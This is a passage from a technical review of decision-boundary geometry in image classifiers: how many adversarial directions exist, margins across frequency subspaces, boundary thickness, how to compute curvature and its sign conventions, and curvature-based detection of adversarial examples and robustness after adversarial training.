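According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that adversarial examples fill continuous stretches along the direction of the fast gradient sign method. On this view, a perturbation's direction matters more than its exact end point. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues then tried to count how many independent directions lead to adversarial examples.

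One method treats the loss as linear near the image and looks for orthogonal steps that each raise it by a chosen amount. The squared cosines between orthogonal directions and the gradient add up to at most 1, so at most $1/\alpha^2$ of these directions can have a cosine of at least $\alpha$ with the gradient. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) constructs similar sets of directions for perturbations with a limit on the change to each pixel instead of on the Euclidean length.

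The same limit applies to a flat boundary at distance $r$. A direction whose cosine with the shortest route is $\alpha$ meets the boundary at distance $r/\alpha$, so at most $(t/r)^2$ orthogonal directions can reach it within a distance $t$. For $r = 0.1$, up to six orthogonal directions can reach it within 0.25, and up to 50 within about 0.71. So a boundary can be close in many orthogonal directions even if it has no curvature.

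For a fully connected network trained on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44.28 orthogonal directions in which a step of length at most 5 changed the label. About 25 of these also caused errors in a second network. When they combined the directions at random into perturbations of length 5, the first network misclassified 99 per cent of the perturbed images and the second misclassified 89 per cent. Convolutional networks had fewer such directions, averaging 15.18, of which 2.24 also caused errors in the second network.

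Paiton and colleagues object that these directions were not orthogonal. Tramèr and colleagues constructed orthogonal perturbations, added them to the image, and then clipped each pixel to the range from 0 to 1, which can change the angle between two perturbations. For example, if an image has two pixels with values 0 and 0.5, the changes (0.2, 0.2) and (−0.2, 0.2) are orthogonal before clipping. The first pixel cannot go below 0, so clipping turns the second change into (0, 0.2), which is at 45 degrees to the first. When Paiton and colleagues checked the method on 100 MNIST images, no pair of perturbations was exactly orthogonal after clipping.

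This makes the figure of 44 unreliable. Tramèr and colleagues measured an average distance of 1.64 along the adversarial direction for a similar, deeper network, and a single flat boundary that far away could be reached within a distance of 5 along only nine orthogonal directions. Clipping could explain some of the difference between nine and 44, but so could curvature, boundaries with several other classes, or a few images especially close to the boundary. The objection weakens the wider claim less, because perturbations can point in many different directions without being exactly orthogonal. The random combinations also changed the label almost every time, which would be unlikely if the adversarial examples lay in small pockets.

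The CIFAR-10 search avoids the objection because it keeps the directions orthogonal and the pixels valid at the same time. Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are not isolated, and the 50 directions are good evidence for this on CIFAR-10. Finding so many directions also makes it unlikely that all the boundaries are flat. In a linear classifier with ten classes, each region has at most nine flat boundaries. Each direction found by an exact version of their search would rule out at least one boundary, because all later directions would run parallel to it, so the search would end after at most nine directions. However, an inexact search or the limits on pixel values could also add some directions.

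Even if the boundary is close in 50 directions, the adversarial examples beyond it may not form a single region. They may have different labels, and the experiment did not test for paths between them.

### Which directions are close

In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) argue that a network puts its boundary close to the data only in directions that help it tell the classes in the training data apart, and that its output changes little in the others. They tested this with a version of DeepFool that moves only within a chosen subspace, and called the distance it finds to the boundary the margin in that subspace.

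The first experiment used artificial data in 100 dimensions, where two classes differed in one direction and the other 99 contained only noise. A fully connected network with ten hidden layers classified all the test data correctly.

| Where the search could move | Median margin |
|---|---|
| The one informative direction | 2.50 |
| All 99 noise directions | 12.36 |
| Three random directions from the whole space | 27.90 |
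| Three random directions among the noise directions | 102.0 |

The boundary is closest in the informative direction, as expected. The distance in the third row is about twice the flat-boundary estimate of $2.5 \times \sqrt{100/3} \approx 14$, but it comes from a single random subspace, and the estimate is loose when there are only three dimensions. The row also shows why random directions are a poor way to find out which features a network uses. Each one mixes a little of the informative direction with a lot of noise, so the boundary looks similarly distant in all of them.

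For real images, they needed directions that might match the features in the data, so they used the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns. These patterns range from broad, slow changes in brightness (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies). Networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 had more even margins across frequencies.

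To test whether the pattern came from the data or the architecture, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in the training images and trained new networks on them. On MNIST and ImageNet, the small margins largely moved to the high frequencies. Since the architecture and training method stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the data determine in which directions the boundary is close.

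A network trained on CIFAR-10 images with the high frequencies removed had very large margins at high frequencies, and its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images was only about 3 per cent lower than that of a network trained on the unfiltered images. The network trained on unfiltered images was only 27.45 per cent accurate on the filtered ones, evidently because it had learned to rely on fine detail that the other network barely needed.

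Small changes to the training data can also move the boundary a long way. In another artificial dataset, the classes alternated in wide bands along one direction and were separated by a narrow gap along another. When the gap was very narrow, the network used the bands. Once the gap passed a certain width, the network abruptly switched to using it, which let it separate the classes with a single, nearly flat boundary. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conjecture that training prefers solutions in which all the examples of a class lie in one connected region, joined by straight paths where possible.

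Adversarial training has a similar effect. Its perturbations of CIFAR-10 images were mostly at low frequencies, yet the margin grew most at high frequencies. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues replaced 100 training images with adversarial versions and trained the network a little more, the boundary moved much farther away from those images in the original adversarial directions. It moved much less around 1,000 unaltered images, and test accuracy stayed at 90 per cent. Measuring the distance to the boundary on images used in adversarial training could therefore make a network look more robust than it is.

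Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues chose not to limit pixels to their valid range when measuring these margins. A large margin may therefore end at an input that is not a possible image, and the figures are not directly comparable with those of Paiton and colleagues.

### Boundary thickness

Boundary thickness measures how quickly the network's confidence changes near the boundary, which the distance to the boundary does not capture. *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (Yang, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the length of the stretch between two inputs of different classes where the confidence is intermediate.

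Let $x_r$ and $x_s$ be two inputs with predicted labels $i$ and $j$, and let $x(t) = t x_r + (1-t) x_s$ be the points on the segment between them. Let $g_{ij}(x)$ be the softmax probability of label $i$ minus that of label $j$. It is close to 1 where the network is confident in $i$, and zero on the boundary between the two labels. For two chosen limits $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the thickness is

$$\Theta = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|x_r - x_s\| \int_0^1 \mathbf{1}\{\alpha < g_{ij}(x(t)) < \beta\}\, dt\,\right].$$

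The integral is the fraction of the segment on which $g_{ij}$ lies between the two limits. Multiplying it by the segment's length gives a distance, which $\mathbb{E}$ averages over many pairs. Yang and colleagues take a random training image as $x_r$ and an adversarial example made from it as $x_s$. In their main experiments $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0.75$, so they count the part of the segment where the original label still leads, but by less than 0.75.

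With $\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 1$ and $x_s$ at the nearest boundary point, the length for one image is its ordinary distance to the boundary. With other settings, thickness can change while the boundary stays where it is. For a linear classifier with two classes and weights $w$, the difference in probability reaches 0.75 when the logit difference is $\ln 7 \approx 1.95$, so the thickness is $1.95/\|w\|$. Doubling the weights and the offset doubles every logit difference, which halves the thickness without moving the boundary. Thickness therefore depends on the scale of the logits as well as on the shape of the class regions.

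Yang and colleagues trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10 in three ways: without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), with weight decay, and with mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images with blended labels. They measured boundary thickness on 320 images at a time. Mixup gave the thickest boundaries and training without weight decay the thinnest. Accuracy on images with noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion followed the same order. The boundaries also became thinner with each cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps.

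One set of adversarial training experiments varied five techniques that reduce overfitting, including weight decay and early stopping. Networks with thicker boundaries had a smaller gap between accuracy on adversarial examples made from training images and accuracy on those made from test images. Thickness was more useful here than the ordinary margin, which did not distinguish networks with different gaps.

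These results do not show that thickness itself makes a network robust, because weight decay and mixup also change much else in a network. Mixup directly trains the network to be less certain between images, so it thickens the boundary almost by design. The first experiment also limited how much thickness it could measure. Its adversarial examples were at most 1.0 away from the original images, so no segment could contribute more than 1.0 to the average. If a network's confidence stays intermediate beyond that distance, the measured thickness is too low.

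## How to compute the curvature of a boundary

Both flat and curved boundaries can be close to an image in many directions, so distances alone cannot show how a boundary bends. To measure curvature, we need the second derivatives of the network's scores at a point on the boundary. Published formulas differ in how they handle the direction perpendicular to the boundary and in which shapes have positive curvature, and both differences have caused confusion.

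### From the logit difference to a curvature

Let $z$ be a point on the boundary between labels $i$ and $j$, where the logit difference $F = f_i - f_j$ is zero. The gradient $\nabla F$ at $z$ is perpendicular to the boundary and points in the direction in which $F$ rises fastest. Dividing it by its length gives the unit normal $n$. Any unit vector $v$ perpendicular to $n$ is a tangent direction.

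Suppose we take a small step of length $t$ along $v$. If the boundary is flat, we are still on it. If it is curved, we have to move a further distance $s$ along $n$ to get back. To second order,

$$F(z + tv + sn) \approx s\,\|\nabla F\| + \tfrac{1}{2}t^2\, v^T H v,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of $F$. Setting this to zero gives

$$s = -\frac{t^2}{2}\cdot\frac{v^T H v}{\|\nabla F\|}.$$

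A circle of radius $R$ departs from its tangent line by about $t^2/(2R)$. The boundary therefore bends along $v$ like a circle whose curvature, $1/R$, is the size of

$$\kappa(v) = \frac{v^T H v}{\|\nabla F\|}.$$

This is the normal curvature, in the form that Fawzi and colleagues use. Doubling every score does not change the labels, so it should not change the curvature. The curvature stays the same because $H$ and $\nabla F$ both double.

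Curvature is one divided by a length, so its value depends on the pixel scale. A curvature of 10 with pixels scaled from 0 to 1 becomes 0.039 with pixels scaled from 0 to 255. Whether a curvature is large depends on how far we move along the boundary. With a curvature of 10, a step of 0.1 tangent to the boundary takes us about 0.05 off it. If the image is 0.1 from the boundary, that is half the distance between them.

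### Principal curvatures

In a space of $d$ dimensions, the boundary has $d - 1$ tangent directions at right angles to one another. To find the principal curvatures, we look for the tangent direction with the highest curvature, then for the highest at right angles to it, and so on. They are also the eigenvalues of a single matrix,

$$G = \frac{P H P}{\|\nabla F\|}, \qquad P = I - n n^T,$$

in which $P$ removes the part of any vector that lies along the normal.

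This matrix has $d$ eigenvalues, one more than there are principal curvatures. The extra one is always zero and belongs to $n$, which is not a direction along the boundary. For a pipe of radius $R$, the eigenvalues are $1/R$ around the pipe, zero along its length and zero for the normal (ignoring signs). Fawzi and colleagues identify the principal curvatures with the nonzero eigenvalues, but this would also discard the zero along the pipe's length, which is a real principal curvature. Writing $H$ in a basis of $d - 1$ tangent directions is safer because the resulting matrix has only $d - 1$ eigenvalues.

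Paiton and colleagues also measure curvature within a chosen subspace, by restricting the curvature matrix to the directions in it. Slicing the boundary with the subspace and measuring the curvature of the intersection gives a different result unless the slice contains the normal to the boundary. For example, a plane that passes 0.8 from the centre of a sphere of radius 1 cuts it in a circle of radius 0.6, which has a curvature of 1.67, while the sphere has a curvature of 1.

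### Mean curvature from random directions

For a CIFAR-10 image, the Hessian has about 9.4 million entries. For an ImageNet picture it has about 23 billion, which would take up some 90 gigabytes at four bytes each. Fawzi and colleagues therefore estimate the mean curvature without building the matrix. They need only the product $Hu$ for a chosen vector $u$, which software can compute as the gradient of the single number $\nabla F \cdot u$. The procedure is:

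1. Find a boundary point and compute $\nabla F$ and $n$ there.
2. Draw a random direction $v$ of length 1 and remove its normal part: $u = v - (v \cdot n)\,n$.
3. Compute $u^T H u / \|\nabla F\|$.
4. Repeat with new directions and take the average.

The average approaches the sum of the principal curvatures divided by $d$. Fawzi and colleagues write $d - 1$ instead, which is the correct divisor for the mean curvature. Multiplying the average by $d/(d-1)$ therefore gives the mean curvature. This changes the estimate by only 0.03 per cent for CIFAR-10 but doubles it in two dimensions.

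Estimates of mean curvature from a few random directions can be very noisy. Suppose a boundary in 3,072 dimensions has ten principal curvatures of 10, ten of −5, and is flat in every other direction. Its mean curvature is about 0.016, and the typical error from a single random direction is also about 0.016. Averaging over 100 directions reduces the error to about a tenth of the mean. The mean is also a poor guide to the curvature in individual directions, since here it is close to zero although the boundary bends with a radius of 0.1 in ten of them.

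Fawzi and colleagues used this estimate to detect adversarial examples, with two shortcuts. First, they computed the derivatives at the input instead of at the nearest boundary point. This gives the curvature of the surface through the input on which $F$ is constant, which approximates the boundary's curvature well only if the boundary is close. For example, if $F = 1 - \|x\|^2$, the boundary is a sphere of radius 1 with curvature 1, but an input 0.1 inside it lies on a sphere of radius 0.9 with curvature 1.11. Second, they averaged over the surfaces between the predicted label and every other label, including any parts that are not on the decision boundary because a third label scores higher there.

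### The sphere check and a disputed formula

Paiton and colleagues argue that formulas based on a projected Hessian give the wrong curvature for a decision boundary. They tested such formulas on the sphere where $F(x) = \|x\|^2$ equals $r^2$, whose principal curvatures are all $1/r$ up to sign. One formula comes from *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016), which applied it to networks with random weights. Another comes from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 doctoral thesis.

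For each formula, Paiton and colleagues report the average absolute difference between the curvatures it returns and $1/r$. Their own method had almost no error. The table compares some of their results for Poole and colleagues' formula with the error that one spurious zero would cause.

| Dimensions | Radius | True curvature | Reported error | Error from one spurious zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
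| 2 | 0.1 | 10 | 5.0 | 10/2 = 5.0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 10 | 2.0 | 10/5 = 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 1.0 | 10/10 = 1.0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1/10 = 0.01 |

For a sphere of radius 0.1 in five dimensions, the Hessian is twice the identity matrix and the gradient has length 0.2, so the curvature in every tangent direction is $2/0.2 = 10$, which is correct. The projection sets the eigenvalue in the normal direction to zero, so the five eigenvalues are 10, 10, 10, 10 and 0, and their average difference from 10 is 2.0.

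The same arithmetic reproduces Paiton and colleagues' result for all nine combinations of dimension and radius, though they do not break the error down this way. They averaged over all the curvatures each formula returned, so they counted the zero as a wrong answer. Dropping the zero removes the whole error. Poole and colleagues did not count it, since they describe the principal curvatures as $N - 1$ eigenvalues in a space of $N$ dimensions.

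The derivation by Paiton and colleagues contains the formula they reject. They show that the curvature in a tangent direction $v$ is $-v^T H v/\|\nabla F\|$, which is the projected Hessian with the opposite sign. Their final method describes the boundary as a height $g$ above a flat base and computes the curvature from the derivatives of $g$. If we rotate the axes so that height is measured along the normal, $g$ has zero slope at the chosen point, and the method reduces to the same expression.

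They also tested the formulas on a hyperboloid, comparing the product of the principal curvatures. The hyperboloid was the graph of a function, whereas a decision boundary is a level set, like a contour line on a map. The projected formulas are meant for level sets, so errors on a graph are not evidence against them. The product is also zero whenever it includes the spurious zero, whatever the other curvatures are.

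Paiton and colleagues correctly identify a mistake in the thesis formula as printed. The formula uses $I - \nabla F\,\nabla F^T$ as the projector without first dividing the gradient by its length. If the gradient has length $g$, this matrix multiplies the normal by $1 - g^2$, so it removes the normal, as intended, only if $g = 1$. With $g = 30$, the formula multiplies the normal part of the Hessian by $899^2$, or about 808,000, so that part can outweigh the real curvatures.

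The 2017 preprint by Fawzi and colleagues uses the same unnormalised expression. They call it the projection onto the tangent space, which is true only for a unit normal, so the error may just be in the notation. Poole and colleagues use similar notation but specify that the vector in the projector is the unit normal.

The errors that Paiton and colleagues report for the thesis formula are also hard to explain. For five dimensions and a radius of 0.1, the formula as printed gives four eigenvalues of 10 and one of $0.96^2 \times 10 \approx 9.2$, so the average error should be about 0.16, but they report 0.72.

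A program can pass the sphere check and still be wrong. In the second derivatives of $g$, Paiton and colleagues print the mixed derivative of $F$ with respect to $x_n$ and $x_j$ twice, but the chain rule gives one with $x_j$ and one with $x_i$. The sphere check can't detect this error because all of a sphere's mixed derivatives are zero. The error also has no effect if height is measured along the normal, so it may never have affected their measurements. A cylinder whose axis makes three different angles with the coordinate axes, none a right angle, is a better test because it has nonzero mixed derivatives and its curvatures are still easy to work out by hand.

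### Which shape a minus sign means

To see what the sign means, suppose the region of the input's label is a ball of radius $r$, so the boundary curves around the input. We can take $F$, the score of the input's label minus the score of the other label, to be $r^2 - \|x\|^2$. The Hessian is $-2I$ and the gradient has length $2r$ on the boundary, so $v^T H v/\|\nabla F\| = -1/r$, and a negative value means the boundary curves around the input.

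| Formula | Order of the scores in $F$ | Result for the ball | Meaning of a negative sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawzi and colleagues, definition of curvature | Input's label minus the other | $-1/r$ | Curved around the input |
| Fawzi and colleagues, detection algorithm | Other label minus the predicted one | $+1/r$ | Bulging towards the input |
| Paiton and colleagues, general derivation | Correct label minus the wrong one | $+1/r$ | Bulging towards the input |

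The main formulas of the two papers therefore have opposite signs, yet both papers report that the boundary tends to have negative curvature near natural images. These findings describe opposite shapes if Fawzi and colleagues used the first row of the table, and the same shape if they used the second.

The preprint by Fawzi and colleagues describes negative mean curvature near natural images in its text, but its table reports positive mean curvature for most of the same kind of boundary points. The two agree if the text follows the sign convention of the detection algorithm and the table follows that of the definition. Both would then describe a boundary that bulges towards the image, which would match Paiton and colleagues, but the preprint does not confirm this reading.

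Paiton and colleagues describe positive curvature as the boundary "bowing inward towards x", which could mean that it curves around the image or bulges towards it. They add that the boundary point closest to an image can have positive curvature only if its radius of curvature is larger than its distance from the image. This restriction makes sense only for a boundary that curves around the image, because a tighter curve would bring another part of the boundary closer. A boundary that bulges towards the image has no such limit. The restriction therefore implies that positive curvature means curving around the image, which agrees with their general derivation.

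The sign is still in some doubt even here, because in their final method it depends on the direction in which height increases, and they do not state which direction they chose. The sign matches that of the general derivation if the height axis points away from the image's region, and is reversed if the axis points towards it.

Poole and colleagues describe positive curvature as bending towards the gradient, but their printed formula is positive when the boundary bends away from it. A reader of this literature can therefore infer a boundary's shape from the sign of its curvature only after checking the order of the scores, the direction of the normal and the formula.

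We can tell which way the boundary curves from the network's labels, without a sign convention. From a boundary point $z$, we take a small step $t$ in both directions along a tangent $v$. The boundary curves around the input in that direction if both points get the other class's label, and bulges towards the input if both keep the input's label. For this test to work, $z$ must be closer to the true boundary than the bend we want to detect, which is $\kappa t^2/2$. For a curvature of 1 and a step of 0.01, the bend is 0.00005.

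### Creases in ReLU networks

For a ReLU network, the curvature formula gives zero at almost every boundary point, because the network is linear within each cell of its input space and the second derivatives of $F$ are zero there. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues, 2019) describes the boundary between two classes as flat pieces, one for each cell it crosses. The boundary bends only where two pieces meet.

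They measure the bend by the angle between the pieces. If $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ are the gradients of $F$ in the two neighbouring cells, the angle $\theta$ satisfies

$$\cos\theta = \frac{|\alpha \cdot \alpha'|}{\|\alpha\|\,\|\alpha'\|}.$$

Rescaling the gradients does not affect the angle, and the offsets do not appear in the formula. A network whose scores change quickly with the input can therefore still have a nearly flat boundary. In the plane, for example, $F = y + \max(x, 0)$ has gradient (0, 1) on the left and (1, 1) on the right, so its boundary runs along the horizontal axis and then turns downwards by 45 degrees.

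Balestriero and colleagues also find that, in a network with one hidden layer and orthogonal weights, the boundary bends more sharply where few ReLUs are active. To see why, suppose each active unit adds a vector of the same length to the gradient, perpendicular to the others. Switching on a second unit then turns the gradient by 45 degrees, while switching on a 101st turns it by less than 6 degrees.

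A boundary made of flat pieces can still bend a lot overall if it has many small creases. For example, a polygon with 1,000 equal sides looks almost like a circle, but its curvature is zero along every side and undefined at the corners. To measure how much such a boundary curves, researchers either look at how the gradient changes over a longer step or replace the ReLU with a smooth function.

The first option, a finite difference, replaces the product $Hv$ with

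$$\frac{\nabla F(z + hv) - \nabla F(z)}{h}$$

for a small step $h$. According to Paiton and colleagues, Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors used this method in their work on boundary curvature. The result depends on $h$. In the example with the 45-degree crease, a horizontal step that crosses the crease from the left gives a curvature of $1/h$, which is 100 for a step of 0.01 and 10 for a step of 0.1. A step that stops short of the crease gives zero. If the step crosses many small creases, the result approximates the average bend over that distance, so a curvature from finite differences means little unless the step size comes with it.

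Paiton and colleagues chose the second option and trained networks with the exponential linear unit (ELU), which returns $x$ for positive inputs and $e^x - 1$ for negative ones. Its slope changes continuously, so the boundary has no creases. Its second derivative still jumps at zero, but a unit's input is very unlikely to be exactly zero. Switching from ReLU to ELU had little effect on accuracy, with or without adversarial perturbations. However, two networks with similar accuracy can have different boundaries, so the curvature of an ELU network's boundary is only indirect evidence about that of a ReLU network.

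### The curvature of the loss

Many papers that discuss curvature and adversarial examples measure the curvature of the loss or the scores, not of the boundary. Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, attributes this to the relative ease of computing second derivatives of the loss.

The loss can have high curvature even where the boundary is flat. For example, a linear classifier with two classes and $F = w \cdot x + b$ has a flat boundary. Its cross-entropy loss for label $i$ is $\ln(1 + e^{-F})$, whose Hessian with respect to $x$ is $p(1-p)\,w w^T$, where $p$ is the probability of that label. On the boundary $p = 0.5$, so with $\|w\| = 30$ the second derivative of the loss along the normal is $0.25 \times 900 = 225$. Doubling the weights and the offset raises this derivative to 900 but does not move the boundary.

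All of this curvature lies along the normal, so it describes how fast the loss changes as an input crosses the boundary. With two classes, the loss is constant along the boundary, so the boundary's curvature is the tangent part of the loss's Hessian divided by the length of its gradient, with the sign reversed. This formula generally fails with more classes, because the loss also depends on the scores of other labels and can vary along the boundary.

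### Estimating curvature from labels alone

Sun's method estimates the curvature of the boundary without access to the network's scores or derivatives. It was designed as part of an attack, but the estimate can serve purely as a measurement. It starts from an image and a point on the boundary, and then works as follows:

1. Add small random changes to the boundary point and record which ones produce an adversarial label. Add up the changes that do, subtract those that do not, and use the result as an estimate of the normal.
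2. Take the plane that contains the image, the boundary point and the estimated normal. Search along a semicircle in this plane, from the boundary point towards the image, for a second boundary point.
3. Assume that the boundary between these two points is an arc of a circle. For each possible circle through them, work out the point on the arc closest to the image.
4. Search along the curve formed by these closest points until the label changes. The third boundary point found in this way determines the circle and therefore its curvature.

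The estimate of the normal is rough because it uses far fewer label queries than there are pixel values. If the plane does not contain the true normal, it cuts the boundary at a slant, and the circle can then curve more sharply than the boundary does.

Sun's curvature formula always returns a positive number. It also uses only circles with the image on the outside, so a boundary that curves around the image should appear nearly flat. Its unit of length is the distance from the image to the first boundary point, so we have to divide the result by that distance before comparing it with curvature in pixel units.

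Sun discarded curvatures above 1,000 as unreliable and averaged the rest within bands of distance from the image. For CIFAR-10 the bands covered distances from 1 to 6, whereas the ordinarily trained network of Paiton and colleagues had a label change within 0.5 of every test image. Sun's averages therefore describe parts of the boundary farther from the image than curvatures computed at the nearest boundary point do.

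## What curvature near data has turned out to be, and whether it causes vulnerability

Near an image, the decision boundary curves strongly in only a few directions, and these are among the directions in which small perturbations are most effective. Networks that withstand attacks also tend to have flatter boundaries. Some researchers have concluded that curvature makes networks vulnerable, but the two could have a common cause, and a flat boundary can be just as close to an image as a curved one.

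### Mostly flat, with a few curved directions

Fawzi and colleagues measured curvature near 1,000 CIFAR-10 validation images on two small convolutional networks, LeNet and Network in Network (NiN). For each image they approximated the closest boundary point and computed the principal curvatures there, then averaged them over all images. Each point has 3,071 principal curvatures, and on both networks the large majority were close to zero. The rest were skewed towards negative values. They found the same skew with other images, networks and datasets.

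Negative curvature probably means that the boundary bulges towards the image, although the preprint is inconsistent about this. The conference version of Fawzi and colleagues' paper keeps the wording about negative curvature but adds a footnote that the sign depends on the normal vector and the image, and refers to a drawing for details.

Even if the boundary does bulge towards images, the bulge does not in itself make them more vulnerable. If a flat boundary and a bulging one are at the same shortest distance from an image, the bulging one curves away from the image on all sides, so it is farther away than the flat one in every direction except the shortest.

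### Curved directions that images share

The boundary tends to curve in the same directions near different images. Fawzi and colleagues showed this in three steps:

1. They computed the most curved directions of the boundary near each of 100 training images.
2. They collected these directions in one matrix and extracted its leading singular vectors, which are the directions that best summarise the collection.
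3. At boundary points near 1,000 unseen validation images, they compared the curvature along these vectors with the average curvature along random directions.

On LeNet, the boundary was far more curved along the leading shared directions than along random ones. The first few directions look like Gabor filters when displayed as images. These filters are small striped patches that respond to edges at one position and angle.

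They then took the subspace $S$ spanned by the first 200 shared directions. Noise within $S$ changed many more of LeNet's labels than noise of the same length orthogonal to $S$. The table shows how much of several kinds of perturbation lies in $S$, measured as the length of the projection onto $S$ divided by the length of the perturbation.

| Perturbation | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
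| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Change from shifting the image slightly | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Random noise gives the expected value, $\sqrt{200/3072} \approx 0.26$. For adversarial perturbations on LeNet, about 41 per cent of the squared length lies in $S$ ($0.64^2 \approx 0.41$), so they favour the curved directions but are not confined to them. The difference between two images lies almost entirely outside $S$, which Fawzi and colleagues connect with their finding that straight lines between images of one class usually stay in the class region.

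Noise in $S$ could be more effective than noise outside it even if the boundary were flat. Suppose the boundary is flat near an image, and the shortest route to it has a projection of 0.64 onto $S$, as for LeNet. A random direction in $S$ then has a typical cosine of $0.64/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.045$ with this route, compared with $0.77/\sqrt{2872} \approx 0.014$ for a random direction outside $S$. Noise in $S$ would therefore reach the boundary at about a third of the length needed outside $S$.

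Curved and vulnerable directions can also coincide because the network's label depends on only a few directions. Suppose it depends on only two coordinates, $u$ and $v$, and the class region is $u^2 + v^2 < 1$. In three dimensions, this region is the inside of a cylinder. The boundary curves only in the plane of $u$ and $v$, and every minimal perturbation also lies in that plane. An image at $u = 0.9$, $v = 0$ is 0.1 from the boundary. If we replace the cylinder with a flat boundary at $u = 1$, the curvature disappears, but the image is still 0.1 from the boundary in the same direction.

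Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, provide evidence for this kind of common cause. They analysed boundary curvature to find important directions for NiN on CIFAR-10, then changed an image's component along one direction at a time and recorded the class scores. Some directions were positively or negatively associated with a particular class. For example, changes along one of them turned any "frog" into another class. But along a flat direction, an image of a truck kept its label over the whole range tested.

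Jetley and colleagues conclude that the network classifies images using the same directions that make it vulnerable. If so, removing its sensitivity to those directions would also remove information it needs to classify images correctly. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that the boundary is close mainly in directions that separate the training classes, which is consistent with this conclusion.

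### Detecting adversarial examples from mean curvature

A minimal perturbation places an adversarial example just across the boundary from the original image, so if the boundary bulges towards the original, it curves around the adversarial example. The mean curvature therefore changes sign when we compute it for the new label. Fawzi and colleagues used this sign change to detect adversarial examples without training on any.

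For LeNet on CIFAR-10, the mean curvature had the expected sign near 97 per cent of original images and 96 per cent of perturbed ones. For NiN, the figures were 94 and 93 per cent. Even at LeNet's rates, a detector based on this sign would raise mostly false alarms if attacks were rare. If one image in 100 were adversarial, 10,000 images would produce about 297 false alarms and 96 correct ones.

They also tested the detector on ImageNet, with perturbations from DeepFool. With the best threshold, it was more than 95 per cent accurate on GoogLeNet. It can also estimate the original label by choosing the class with the highest mean curvature under the algorithm's sign convention. This recovered the correct label for 92 per cent of perturbed images on GoogLeNet, 88 per cent on CaffeNet and 74 per cent on VGG-19. The printed pseudocode sets the "perturbed" flag to false in both branches, so anyone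 who implements it has to change the second to true.

The detector became less accurate when Fawzi and colleagues multiplied the GoogLeNet perturbations by 2 and by 5. It uses derivatives at the input in place of derivatives at the boundary, and this approximation is poor for large perturbations, so an attacker could weaken the detector by lengthening the perturbation. Five times the average DeepFool perturbation for GoogLeNet is still only about 1 per cent of the length of the image vector. Fawzi and colleagues suggest combining their detector with others that work better on large perturbations.

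The detector's success on ImageNet is good evidence that the bias in curvature is not limited to small networks. It does not show that the curvature causes adversarial examples, because a detector can work just as well when the two are only correlated.

### Flatter boundaries after adversarial training

Paiton and colleagues measured curvature near 50 CIFAR-10 test images, at boundary points in ten close directions per image. They compared naturally and adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks with smooth activation functions, and found that:

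- the boundary was more curved within the subspace of close directions than within random subspaces;
- the mean curvature was larger at boundary points between an image and an adversarial example than at points between two test images;
- adversarial training made the boundary flatter in both places, with a smaller difference in random subspaces.

The comparison with random subspaces is an easy test. If the boundary curves in only a few of 3,071 directions, ten random directions will mostly miss them. Any ten directions that affect the network's output are likely to show more curvature than random ones.

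For the naturally trained network, the mean curvature near images was mostly negative, which probably means that the boundary bulges towards them. This is compatible with the boundary being close in 50 orthogonal directions, because a class region could resemble a four-pointed star with the image at its centre. The boundary of such a star is close at the four notches, where it bulges inwards, and much farther away at the points. Paiton and colleagues did find some images with a distant boundary between two close directions.

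The paper reports that the training method affected curvature much more than the architecture did. However, the curvature measurements for the larger network, WideResNet-70-16, cover only ten images and eight directions per image. Both architectures are also residual networks, whose connections skip over layers, so the comparison provides little evidence about very different designs. On MNIST the curvatures were smaller overall, but the adversarially trained network had more curvature in the close directions than its CIFAR-10 counterpart.

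Sun compared more networks, estimating curvature from labels alone. The comparison included 17 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers made robust to attacks or random noise. Each had a lower average curvature than the standard classifier with the same architecture, in all five bands of distance from the image.

Sun also reports that curvature reflects how robust a classifier is, but the table supports this less clearly. Of the three CIFAR-10 networks that were robust to perturbations of limited Euclidean length, the most robust had higher curvature than the second most robust in every band.

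Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, took a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10 and trained it for 20 more epochs on adversarial examples from DeepFool. Cross-sections showed that the boundary became flatter and moved away from the images. The curvature of the loss near 100 random test images also fell sharply.

The following table gives the accuracy of both versions under attacks that change each pixel by at most four grey levels.

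| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method, one step | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool, limited per pixel | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| Projected gradient descent, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

Before the extra training, the gradient changed so quickly near an image that a single step along the initial gradient was a poor attack. Afterwards the loss was nearly linear, and one step worked almost as well as 20. A large gap between one-step and many-step attacks is therefore a sign of a curved loss.

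### How a curved loss can shorten the distance

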